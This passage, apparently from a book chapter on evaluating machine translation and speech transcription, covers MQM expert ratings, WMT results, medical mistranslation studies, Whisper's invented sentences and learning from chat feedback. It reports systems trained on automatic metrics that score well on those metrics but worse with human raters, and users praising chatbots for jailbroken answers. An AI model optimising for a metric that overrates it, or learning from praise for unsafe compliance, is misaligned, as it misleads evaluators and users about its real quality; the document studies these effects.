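The first rater's score is 6.1. If a second rater overlooks "by", his score is 1.1, and if a third marks only "by", her score is 5. The segment's final score is the average of the three, about 4.1.

The weights are a matter of judgement. The MQM standard recommended 10 points for a major error. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and settled on 5, which gave a stable ranking while keeping the systems distinguishable. They also dropped the standard's "critical" severity because it depends on what the text is for. As a result, omitting the "not" in an allergy warning carries the same 5-point penalty as mistranslating the lift notice.

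### Professionals against crowd workers

Freitag and colleagues tested their method on translations from the 2020 competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. For each of two language pairs, they took ten sets of translations, some by machines and some by people. They used 1,418 segments from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. Six professional translators per language pair rated the translations, with three rating each segment. The raters could see the full document but did not know who or what had produced each translation.

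WMT's previously published ratings for Chinese-English came from crowd workers, who compared each translation with a human reference translation instead of the Chinese original. They rated only one human translation and ranked it last of nine. The professionals ranked both human translations above all the machine translations, with 3.4 and 3.6 points per segment against 5.0 for the best machine (lower is better).

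The two groups had done different tasks, so the raters themselves were not necessarily the reason. But Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and professionals score the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. The professionals again put both human translations first. The crowd workers put a machine first and the human translations second and seventh. (Three professionals but only one crowd worker scored each segment, so the crowd's ranking was also noisier.)

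One reason is that the worst errors are often the hardest to see. In the Chinese-English translations, 52% of the errors that professionals marked were accuracy errors, such as mistranslations and omissions, and 69% of those were major. Fluency errors, such as bad grammar, made up 30%, and only about a tenth of them were major. Someone who reads only the English can catch bad grammar, but a mistranslation in good English looks fine. A bilingual reader can miss it too, because she has no reason to check the original when the translation reads well.

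Untrained raters may also mark down good translations for not being literal. For the German test, linguists reworded one human translation as much as they could while keeping its meaning. WMT's raters, who for this test were a mixture of researchers and translators, ranked it last of ten, but the professionals ranked it third, behind the other two human translations and ahead of every machine translation. MQM probably helps with this because it requires raters who dislike an unusual phrase to say what is wrong with it.

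### Are machines as good as human translators?

These results mattered to a dispute over "human parity". In 2018 Hassan et al. at Microsoft claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Toral et al. and Läubli et al. replied that professional translators could still tell human and machine translations apart when crowd workers could not. The ratings collected by Freitag et al. supported the critics, at least for the systems of 2020.

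Machine translation has improved a great deal since then. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) report in *REBEAL* that human translations ranked first in WMT's later MQM ratings for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of the three in 2024.

For most languages, WMT now uses a quicker method, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Raters mark errors as major or minor, without categorizing them by type, then score the segment from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 14 of 16. From English into Chinese, the human translation scored 82.1 and the best machine translation 88.4. Into Icelandic, the human translation was still well ahead, with 87.5 against 77.6.

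The quality of human translation varies, however. Professionals produce WMT's human translations, but without the checking that a sworn or published translation gets. In the ratings Kim and colleagues examined, experts marked errors in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair and year.

The ranking can also change with the raters. The human translation from English into Japanese ranked first at WMT 2025. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had other professional translators rate part of the same material. The human translation ranked third when raters compared three translations at once, and fifth when they saw one at a time.

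In 2026 human translators seem to have done better again. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the results from WMT's published ratings and found human translation from scratch ahead of all the machines. Machine translations corrected by people came second or eighth, depending on how the scores were averaged. But human translations were available for only six of the 16 language pairs studied, and raters saw different documents from different systems, so this is weak evidence of a recovery.

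In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic judge ranked the entries in the same competition differently, giving the corrected machine translations the best average rank, 1.3, and human translation from scratch an average of 13.3. The paper suggests that the corrected translations may really have been more polished, or that the judge may have penalised translators for departing from the structure of the original. The human ratings make the second explanation look more likely, and WMT's raters seem to have had the same bias in 2020.

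### What the experts miss

Professionals also overlook errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had experienced MQM raters review previously annotated translations of news from the 2023 competition. The raters saw the original error marks highlighted and could delete them, change them or add more, but didn't know who had made them.

Raters who reviewed their own earlier marks marked 30% more errors in Chinese-English and 41% more in English-German, and deleted only about a tenth of the old marks. On the first reading, they had therefore caught roughly 75% of the errors on the revised list in Chinese-English and 69% in English-German. The share of all errors they caught must be lower, because they will have missed some on the second reading too. Raters who reviewed a colleague's marks added 59% and deleted 25% in Chinese-English, and added 55% and deleted 21% in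 English-German.

The researchers also planted false errors in one document per language pair. They highlighted random one- or two-word spans that none of the three original raters had objected to, and labelled them as major errors. Raters left 13% of these unchanged in Chinese-English and 25% in English-German. A few raters accounted for much of this. The median rater left 9% and 14% unchanged, respectively, but one English-German rater left 79%.

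Reviewing increased agreement between raters. Riley and colleagues measured how often two sets of ratings agreed on whether one translation was better than another, worse or equally good. Initial ratings by different people agreed 53% of the time in Chinese-English and 57% in English-German. After both sets were reviewed, agreement rose to about 57% and 65%, respectively.

This is good evidence that reviewing removes accidental disagreements. Different people produced the two sets of ratings, so they can't have copied each other. If one rater misses "by" and another misses "stair", they will disagree about the translation until each has found both errors.

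But higher agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are right. Raters with the same training may miss the same errors or dislike the same harmless phrase, and a review by one of them won't reveal the problem. Even with 65% agreement, the professionals disagreed on about a third of the comparisons, though they are far better qualified than eBay's annotators.

Showing raters several translations of the same text may help them work faster and agree more closely. Zouhar and colleagues expected that an error in one translation would alert raters to similar errors in the others. When raters saw three translations instead of one, the typical gap between two raters' scores shrank from 20 points to 17, and the time per segment fell from 78 seconds to 54. But raters also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so the better agreement didn't come from a more thorough search. WMT planned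 to use this kind of comparison for its 2026 ratings.

Raters can also start from errors that a language model has already marked. Raters who did so agreed better with the reviewed human ratings than raters who started without marks, and they worked slightly faster. The models, GPT-4 and a specially trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, had marked far fewer errors than people did, though newer models would presumably find more. The planted errors suggest a risk, however, since some raters will accept whatever the model has highlighted.

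### From ratings to a reward signal

The simplest use of expert ratings is to choose between two versions of a system. The experts rate both on the same documents, and the maker releases the version they rate higher, unless it overrules them, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 update to ChatGPT. Freitag and colleagues estimated that 951 ratings per system would be enough to rank their English-German systems in almost the same order as the full data did, and that the Chinese-English systems would need 3,720 each.

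Training takes far more scores than people can provide, so developers train an automatic metric to predict the experts' ratings, much as Meta trained a model to predict hearts. Google's MetricX and its rival xCOMET were both trained on MQM ratings, and MetricX uses the same 0 to 25 scale. Developers had good reason to try this, because in Freitag and colleagues' data, most automatic metrics, including some much simpler ones, agreed with the professionals better than WMT's own human ratings did.

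Once a metric exists, a developer can run it on any translation. The developer can then use the scores to discard poor sentence pairs from the training data, to pick the best of several translations to show the user, or to provide the reward signal for reinforcement learning.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system in the 2025 WMT competition, learned from such a reward, which used xCOMET and an LLM judge to score its translations. WMT's provisional ranking, which came out before the human ratings, used a smaller version of xCOMET, similar LLM judges and two other metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in that ranking in every language pair but one.

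The organisers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that automatic scores might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own translations. The later human ratings differed from the automatic scores. Shy-hunyuan-MT was first on the automatic metrics in all five rows of this table.

| From English into | Human rating of Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human rating of the best other machine |
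|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The Arabic score is probably so low because the system wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of Egyptian. Kocmi and colleagues note that many systems did this, and that metrics usually have no information about which language the translation should be in.

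Elsewhere, Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best system in ten language pairs among entries that kept to the competition's limits on resources, so training on metrics didn't stop it from translating well. The organisers think this training may explain the gap between its automatic and human rankings, and they saw similar gaps for other systems that relied on metrics. But nobody rated a version trained without the metric rewards, so we can't tell how much they helped or hurt.

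### Picking the translation with the best score

Kanojia and colleagues ran a more direct test, using a metric only to choose among finished translations. Seven models translated 3,277 documents with various prompts, producing up to 26 candidates per document.

When the researchers used two metrics together to choose translations, about 150 of the winners were in the wrong language. Of the 198 winners that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, because the metrics had scored fluent Russian above correct Kazakh. The researchers then ranked the candidates with MetricX alone, adding a penalty for the wrong language and a few rules for close calls, and the problem disappeared.

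WMT's human raters later scored the new winners. Translations by GPT-5.5 or Gemini scored within about two points of the strongest systems in the competition, while those by smaller open models scored 14 to 17 points below them. Harder documents don't explain this gap, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's own entry scored almost the same on both groups of documents.

MetricX had overrated some of the models. On average, it gave TranslateGemma better scores than any of the other six, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Human raters gave the selected TranslateGemma translations an average of 54, compared with 79 for GPT-5.5's and 81 for Gemini's, though the translations were of different documents. Kanojia and colleagues warn that developers may have tuned some of the systems on the same kinds of metric used to evaluate them. Google makes both TranslateGemma and MetricX, so such tuning would be easy there.

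Choosing the translation with the highest score causes problems even without such tuning, because a metric's score reflects the metric's error as well as the translation's quality. If 26 translations are equally good and the errors are random with a bell-shaped distribution, the highest score will be about two standard deviations above the average through error alone. The closer the candidates are in quality, the more the choice depends on the metric's errors. On human-rated translations from 2025, MetricX matched human judgments of which of two translations was better only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

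Training on a metric makes this worse, because the system can learn to produce whatever the metric overrates, whereas a selector can only choose from the translations it has. If the metric doesn't penalize a certain kind of error, training on it can't correct that error.

Wrong names may be an error of this kind. Many metrics compare a translation with a human reference. Kim and colleagues introduced errors into the references, in one example changing the painter Vicente Siso to Pablo Picasso. When the error was a wrong name, MetricX scored the translation higher with the corrupted reference than with the original in 23% of cases, and xCOMET did so in 27%. For a missing or added "not", the figures were 4% and 7%.

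### How rare an error can experts find?

Zouhar and colleagues' raters took 78 seconds per segment when they saw one translation at a time. The segments had 10 to 120 words. At this speed, a rater can finish about 280 segments in a six-hour day. Full MQM would probably take longer, because these raters didn't have to choose error categories.

By the rule of three, an error that occurs in at least 3/n of all segments has at least a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of n.

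| Segments rated once | Rating time | Rarest error likely to appear |
|---|---|---|
| 951 (enough to rank the English-German systems) | 21 hours | 1 in 320 |
| 3,720 (enough to rank the Chinese-English systems) | 80 hours | 1 in 1,240 |
| 10,000 | 216 hours | 1 in 3,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 21,600 hours | 1 in 330,000 |

The work in the last row would take one rater about 16 years. If raters notice only 70% of errors, an error must be about 1.4 times as common to be found as reliably as if they noticed every error.

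Ratings that are good enough to choose the better version can therefore provide almost no information about an error that occurs once in a million uses. A larger budget doesn't help much. According to the MQM guidelines that Freitag and colleagues summarise, rating costs about a dollar per segment with three raters, so rating a million segments would cost about a million dollars, and the error would appear in them only once on average.

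In a small product, experts can still find rare errors sooner than users do. In the earlier example, one in 1,000 occurrences of an error led to a useful report. At that rate, an expert who notices 70% of errors finds about as many in 280 segments as users usefully report in roughly 200,000 uses. If an app has fewer than 200,000 uses a day, one full-time rater reading 280 randomly sampled segments a day will find a rare error sooner than its users will. With 10 million uses a day, users will find it about 50 times as fast as the rater, provided they can recognise it.

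Evaluators can also choose text likely to expose errors instead of sampling at random. In 2025, for some kinds of text, WMT used a program to pick documents that looked hard to translate, then had people rate the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most. Raters find more errors per hour this way, but the share of bad segments in such a sample doesn't estimate the share in ordinary use. Selecting text by how much the translations differ also misses any error that all the systems make in the same way.

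The sample can be much smaller once a user's report has pointed to a particular error. A translator can check 100 sentences containing "bis" in a little over two hours.

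## Errors the user cannot see: translation and transcription in medicine

Translation errors in hospitals may go unreported because neither the doctor nor the patient notices them. Suppose an emergency doctor writes "Hold your blood thinner until Friday." In medical English, to hold a drug is to stop taking it, but a translation program produces a fluent Chinese sentence that means "Keep taking your blood thinner until Friday." Neither the doctor nor the patient can read both versions, and if the patient starts to bleed, both may blame his illness.

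Unlike the tenant in Leipzig, who found a broken lift, users here almost never notice the error, so even a very busy translation service could wait decades for a report.

Some medical mistranslations are easier to spot. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) found that Google Translate turned a warning about a patient's level of Coumadin, a blood thinner, into a Chinese warning about his soybean level. In Armenian, it turned permission to take ibuprofen into permission to take an anti-tank missile. A patient would realise that something was wrong but would not know what the doctor had meant.

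### Discharge instructions

American hospitals give patients going home written instructions about their drugs, symptoms to watch for and follow-up visits. Professional translation often takes days, so some doctors use a free translation tool.

In 2019 Khoong and colleagues had professional translators check Google Translate's translations of emergency discharge instructions. Taira and colleagues report that 8% of the Spanish translations in that study were inaccurate and 2% were potentially harmful, compared with 19% and 8% of the Chinese translations.

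Taira and colleagues asked 20 bilingual volunteers with no medical or linguistic training to judge Google Translate's versions of 20 common instructions. The translations kept their meaning 94% of the time in Spanish, 90% in Tagalog, 83% in Korean, 82% in Chinese, 78% in Vietnamese, 68% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. Four of the languages had only two volunteers each, so these figures are rough. The researchers had expected less common languages to do worse because Google Translate learns from user feedback, but a shortage of translated text to train on probably matters more.

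Newer systems do better, at least in widely used languages. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, the review *Beyond translation* gives the study's figures as about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate. At most 6% of the instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error.

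In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate 100 real instructions into Spanish. Two doctors and two medical interpreters rated the translations an average of 5.0 out of 5 for clinical safety. One reviewer objected to "conmoción cerebral" for "concussion", but the team judged the term acceptable. By the rule of three, a harmful error could still occur in up to 3% of such instructions.

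Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, found much larger differences between languages. They divided 34 instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections and compared professional translations with a Microsoft translation model's. Professional translators scored both without knowing which was which. The table gives the share of sections with an error that could delay or impair care or harm the patient.

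| Language | Machine | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

The scoring guide includes an example of a harmful error in translated instructions for a child whose breathing gets worse. The translation kept "I do not feel good" but left out the sentence about taking rescue medication. A parent who reads only the translation has no reason to suspect that a sentence is missing.

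The hospital had chosen a dedicated translation model partly because its informatics staff feared that a language model would invent text. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a test of only four instructions, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found potentially harmful errors in translations by Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot but none in ChatGPT-4's. These tests used systems from about 2024 or earlier. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but a doctor who has seen many good translations has less reason to check the next one.

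### Quality estimates and back-translation

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of helping doctors judge a translation they can't read. The researchers deliberately chose 28 error-prone sentences from real discharge instructions and showed them, with Google Translate's Chinese versions, to 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. Three bilingual doctors judged 13 of the translations inadequate.

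Each participant first decided, without help, whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. The participants then decided again with one of two aids:

- Thirty doctors saw a quality estimate. A program compared the English and Chinese and reported that the translation was consistent with the original, kept most of its meaning or kept only some of it.
- Thirty-five doctors saw a back-translation, which is the Chinese translated back into English, again by Google Translate.

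The researchers took account of how confident the doctors were, on a scale from 1 to 5:

score = average over all sentences of ± (confidence / 5)

The sign is plus for a correct decision and minus for a wrong one. A doctor who is right about one sentence with a confidence of 5 and wrong about another with a confidence of 2 scores (1 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.3, or 30%.

With quality estimates, the average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6, apparently in percent. With back-translations, it rose from 7.9 to 8.6, which could easily be due to chance. Yet doctors with back-translations were much better at stopping the dangerous errors. The table shows how many made the right decision about six of the bad translations.

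| Content of the instruction | Clinical risk of the translation | With back-translation | With quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Do not drink or drive on this painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
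| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The quality estimates were often too high. Nine of the 28 translations carried at least a moderate risk, yet the program rated two of these nine as consistent with the original and five more as keeping most of the meaning. A doctor who sees "most of the meaning" can't tell whether the missing part is a polite phrase or a dose, but with a back-translation she can compare the drugs and doses herself.

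Back-translation made it harder to recognise good translations, probably because translating the text back adds errors of its own. Neither aid enabled most doctors to catch the error in the warning about ibuprofen and aspirin. Doctors had more confidence in the quality estimates, rating them 2.6 out of 5 compared with 1.6 for back-translation, although they missed more of the dangerous errors when using the estimates.

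Translating a text back into its original language can also hide an error. If the building manager in Leipzig checks the English version of the lift notice this way, the mistaken "by Friday" will probably become "bis Freitag", which is what the original notice said.

### A table of questions

The most successful aid in the experiment by Ki and colleagues was a table of questions and answers. A language model writes questions about the original text, answers them once from the original and once from the back-translation, and shows both answers. For the blood thinner, one question might be whether the patient should take the drug on Thursday. The answer is "no" from the original and "yes" from the back-translation, so the doctor does not have to spot the one word that matters. Because the table relies on a back-translation, it would miss the error in the lift notice too.

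The 73 participants were English speakers with little or no Spanish. Half of the 20 translations they judged needed correction by a bilingual person, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Participants made the right decision in 76.5% of cases with the table, 71.6% with a back-translation, 69.3% with a language model's explanation of the translation's quality and 64.7% with highlighted errors. The highlights were in the Spanish text, which the participants couldn't read.

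Participants found the explanations as helpful as the table, but the explanations misled them more often. They changed a right decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases after reading an explanation, compared with 7.8% after seeing the table. In most groups, participants also remained worse at recognising bad translations than good ones.

These aids are for the person who wrote the original. A patient who reads only Chinese gains nothing from seeing his instructions translated back into English.

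### What people overlook in a conversation

People in a conversation can ask each other what they mean, which should make errors easier to find. Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, studied 19 typed conversations held through Google Translate. In each, one participant wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Igbo or Tagalog. The pairs played roles such as landlord and tenant, and each person saw only translations of the other's messages. Afterwards the researchers interviewed the participants and showed the bilingual ones the original messages.

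In one conversation, a parent told a prospective nanny that her child had a cashew allergy and asked about training with an EpiPen, an emergency injector. The Igbo translation led the nanny to think the child was stubborn. He replied that he could handle the children, which the parent took to mean he could handle the allergy. When interviewed about the conversation, he said he had understood everything, and realized his mistake only when he saw the original message.

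Participants treated a fluent message that suited the conversation as evidence of a correct translation. When a message confused them, the researchers counted 60 cases where they ignored the confusing part, 21 where they guessed and 20 where they asked for clarification. In another 8, they gave a general reply, repeated themselves or simplified. Participants thus ignored the confusing part or guessed in about three quarters of the recorded cases, and a system like Alexa's would have great difficulty using those responses.

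People also blamed each other for the program's mistakes. A tenant politely asked when somebody could fix the ceiling. The landlord received "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling" and was surprised by the tenant's tone. Someone who thinks the other person is rude has no reason to report a translation error.

Frequent users do have ways to check a translation. Those surveyed by Robertson, Deng and colleagues in *Three Directions for the Design of Human-Centered Machine Translation* described translating the text back, comparing several tools and asking someone who knew the language. They preferred to ask a speaker, but often none was available.

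### Whisper's invented sentences

Transcription creates a similar problem for anyone who reads the text without hearing the recording. Whisper, a speech recognition model OpenAI released in 2022, usually transcribes very accurately but sometimes adds sentences that nobody said.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested the transcription system Whisper on 13,140 English recordings averaging 10 seconds. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others formed a comparison group. Both groups told stories such as Cinderella, described pictures and talked about their lives.

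The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper in April and again in May 2023. They had noticed that invented text often changed from one run to the next, so they used a program to find recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. They checked these by hand and found that Whisper had invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses any invention that was the same both times.

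One speaker said a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added a garbled passage in which he didn't have a "terror knife" but killed a number of people. After a sentence about Cinderella dancing with the prince, it added "Thank you for watching!" The researchers classed 38% of the transcripts with invented text as harmful because they contained violence, made-up facts about people or false signs of authority such as website links.

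An ordinary transcription error is often easier to recognise than a sentence the system has added. A reader who sees "orchestra violence" can work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins", but an added sentence about a knife may contain no clue that the speaker never said it.

Whisper invented text more often for speakers with aphasia, who already have trouble making themselves understood, than for the comparison group (1.7% versus 1.2%). Koenecke and colleagues suspect that long pauses are partly responsible, because they leave Whisper with background noise to transcribe instead of speech.

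OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, and that December its transcripts of only 12 of the 187 recordings still contained invented text. Luck can't explain the improvement, since 125 of the recordings had led to invented text in both earlier runs. The researchers found nothing comparable when they ran the same recordings through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. But they had selected these recordings because Whisper failed on them, and the other systems might have failed on different ones.

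Other systems besides Whisper have this problem too. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three newer systems, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25% to 29% of a set of noise recordings that should have produced none. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that Whisper is still widely used and that developers have trained other models on its transcripts, which can pass on its faults.

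Recordings without speech are useful for testing because any text in the transcript is an error, which a program can count without a listener or a user's complaint. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues reduced the rate on a different set from 87% to 27% by adjusting the model's internal signals while it ran. These tests don't measure how often a system invents a sentence in the middle of a real conversation.

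*Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes another way to reduce invented text on speech-free recordings, which cuts it by over 80%. The paper argues that reviewers can recognise and remove most inventions that occur during speech. That may be true of a phrase like "Thank you for watching!", but an invented symptom would be harder to spot without the recording.

### A medical product that deleted the recordings

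In October 2024, the Associated Press article *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported that hospitals were using tools based on Whisper, despite OpenAI's warning against using it in "high-risk domains". (Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*.) One of these tools, made by Nabla, transcribed and summarised visits to the doctor. More than 30,000 clinicians used it, and it had handled an estimated 7 million visits.

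Nabla erased the original audio for what it called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." OpenAI told the journalists that it was working to reduce invented text and that it used feedback in its updates.

Nabla's chief technology officer, Raison, and a colleague, Humeau, replied in *How Nabla uses Whisper* that the company had trained its own version of Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical conversations. The transcript didn't go directly into the patient's record. A language model checked each fact in a summary of the visit against the transcript and other information about the patient, and the doctor then reviewed the summary soon after the visit. Raison and Humeau argued that storing all recordings would create more privacy and ethical problems than it solved, but doctors could choose to have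 Nabla store a visit's audio if their employer allowed it and the patient agreed.

Nabla (2024) also ran its own model on the 187 recordings that had caused trouble for Whisper. Reviewers compared the results with the human transcripts three times and found no invented text. This is good evidence of an improvement, since even the updated Whisper had failed on 12 of the recordings. But by the rule of three, the model could still invent text for up to 1.6% of similar recordings. Short recordings of people telling stories also differ from medical consultations.

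The automatic check misses errors that are already in the transcript. If the transcript contains an invented drug, a summary that mentions the drug agrees with it. The doctor's review is a better safeguard because she was in the room, but it depends on her memory and on how carefully she reads at the end of a busy day. Raison and Humeau also pointed out that nearly 10,000 doctors had given feedback and that invented text had "never been reported as a significant issue". That suggests glaring inventions were rare, but it is weak evidence that plausible ones were.

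### Who does the checking

Back-translations and question tables help doctors notice more of the errors because they present the translated content in a language the doctor can read. Stored audio can be used to prove that a sentence in the transcript was invented, but only if somebody listens to it. A quality estimate mostly leaves the checking to another program, and the doctor can't tell when that program is wrong.

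Martos and colleagues explain that American rules bar hospitals from using machine translation without human review when accuracy is essential or the text is critical to a patient's access to care. Human review works much better than a warning label because the reviewer can read both languages. But professionals miss errors too, and review takes time. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. If no reviewer is available, the patient may get the instructions only in English.

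Reminding doctors to check the output carefully makes them responsible for errors they have no means of finding. Khoong and colleagues recommended giving patients the English text as well as the translation, which at least allows a bilingual relative or pharmacist to notice a mistake.

Taira and colleagues recommend giving the patient the English instructions, having an interpreter explain them, and then using teach-back, which means asking him to say in his own words what he will do. If the patient with the blood thinner had already received the faulty translation, teach-back could also expose the error. If the doctor asked when he would take his next pill and he answered "tonight", she would realise that something had gone wrong. She could correct him, but unless she also reported the translation, the program would make the same mistake with the next patient.

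## Chatbots that learn from users' reactions

When a chatbot gets something wrong, the user often says so in the next message. Complaining can get the user a better answer within seconds, whereas an error report may help other people months later. These complaints are implicit feedback, like the rephrased requests that Alexa learned from.

### Finding feedback in ordinary chat

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts such messages into five types. The table illustrates each type with an invented reply from the building manager in Leipzig, who has asked a chatbot to write a notice about the lift. It also gives the number of real cases of each type that one of the researchers found by reading 223 English conversations from a public collection.

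| Type of feedback | What the manager might type next | Real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "I need a notice for tenants, about the lift" | 37 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, it's out until Friday, not from Friday" | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure about the date?" | 24 |
| Praises the answer | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

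About a third of the conversations contained feedback. To find it automatically, the researchers gave a language model each conversation with a description of the five types of feedback, and asked it to copy out any feedback and name its type. A short program discarded passages that didn't appear in the user's messages. The model marked 134 passages, of which only 58 were real feedback. Some of the mistakes were debatable. For example, after a chatbot explained how it worked, a user asked "Can I make you on my own computer?", and the model counted this as a request for clarification.

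Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, which made the test harder. Even with an improved prompt, a language model found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

Chat contains so much feedback that a developer can miss most of it and still have enough. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in a million ChatGPT conversations. It classified 26.5% of them as another attempt at the same request with some feedback, and 1.25% as praise. Even praise was more common than hearts were on Meta's chatbot.

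Praise is the riskier kind of feedback to learn from. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise a chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. In one of their two collections, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to jailbreak the model, or get it to ignore its safety training, and the users were encouraging it to go further.

Shops have a clearer signal because a customer either buys the product or doesn't. But *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that purchases are rare and come late, and describes a system that also learns from what shoppers say during the conversation, whether or not they buy anything. eBay's researchers similarly found shoppers' search words more useful than their star ratings.

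### Does the complaint improve the answer?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. An annotator preferred the new versions' answers in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the original models had no chat training, so training on ordinary chatbot answers might have helped just as much.

Liu and colleagues used a stricter baseline. They collected conversations in which a user had complained. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, then wrote two sets of new answers, one using the old answer and the complaint, and the other using only the original request. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 new answers of each kind.

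An LLM judge scored the trained models on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written for the purpose, while WildBench has real users' requests, which are harder and about five times as long. These are the results for one of the two collections of conversations:

| New answers used in training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
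| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | -19.0 |
| Written from the request alone | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints improved answers to the short MT-Bench questions but worsened answers to the long WildBench ones. With the other collection, it improved only Vicuna's answers on MT-Bench and again worsened both models' answers on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already spell out what they want in WildBench requests, and that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it follow instructions less closely.

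The comparison also changes two things at once, because GPT-4o-mini received the weaker model's old answer only when it received the complaint. It may have kept too much of that answer.

The scoring may have been unfair as well. Liu and colleagues used a reward model, which scores answers by predicted human preference, to compare the two kinds of new answer. The model scored the answer written with the complaint higher in 19% of cases when given only the original request, and in 48% when also given the complaint. A judge who doesn't know what the user turned out to want can underrate an answer that provides it. Even at 48%, though, the answers written with the complaint did no better than the others.

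Jin and colleagues had more success. They also rewrote answers in response to complaints, but discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, and found such filtering essential. In a separate experiment on mathematics, feedback raised a model's average accuracy from 26.5% to 31.8%. The users were simulated, however, and made remarks like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error" because human annotators had already located the mistakes. Students who need help with a problem may not be able to locate the mistakes themselves.

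Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did without sorting or rewriting. Their method shows the model the user's next message and measures how this changes the probability of each word in the answer it is learning from:

adjustment = log(probability after seeing the next message / probability before)

In their example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that the answer should have been only yes or no. If the objection lowers the probability of the word "water" from 0.5 to 0.05, the adjustment is log(0.1), or about -2.3, and training makes "water" less likely in that position. If the probability of "YES" hardly changes, its adjustment is close to zero. Unlike a star rating, a complaint can therefore identify the faulty words.

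After training on 14,000 real conversations, the model Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests. On the two tests that don't need an LLM judge, the gains were small, from 83.9% to 85.0% on following instructions and from 62.5% to 63.3% on general knowledge. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, got slightly worse at hard mathematics and programming questions.

### Repaired errors that the judge overlooks

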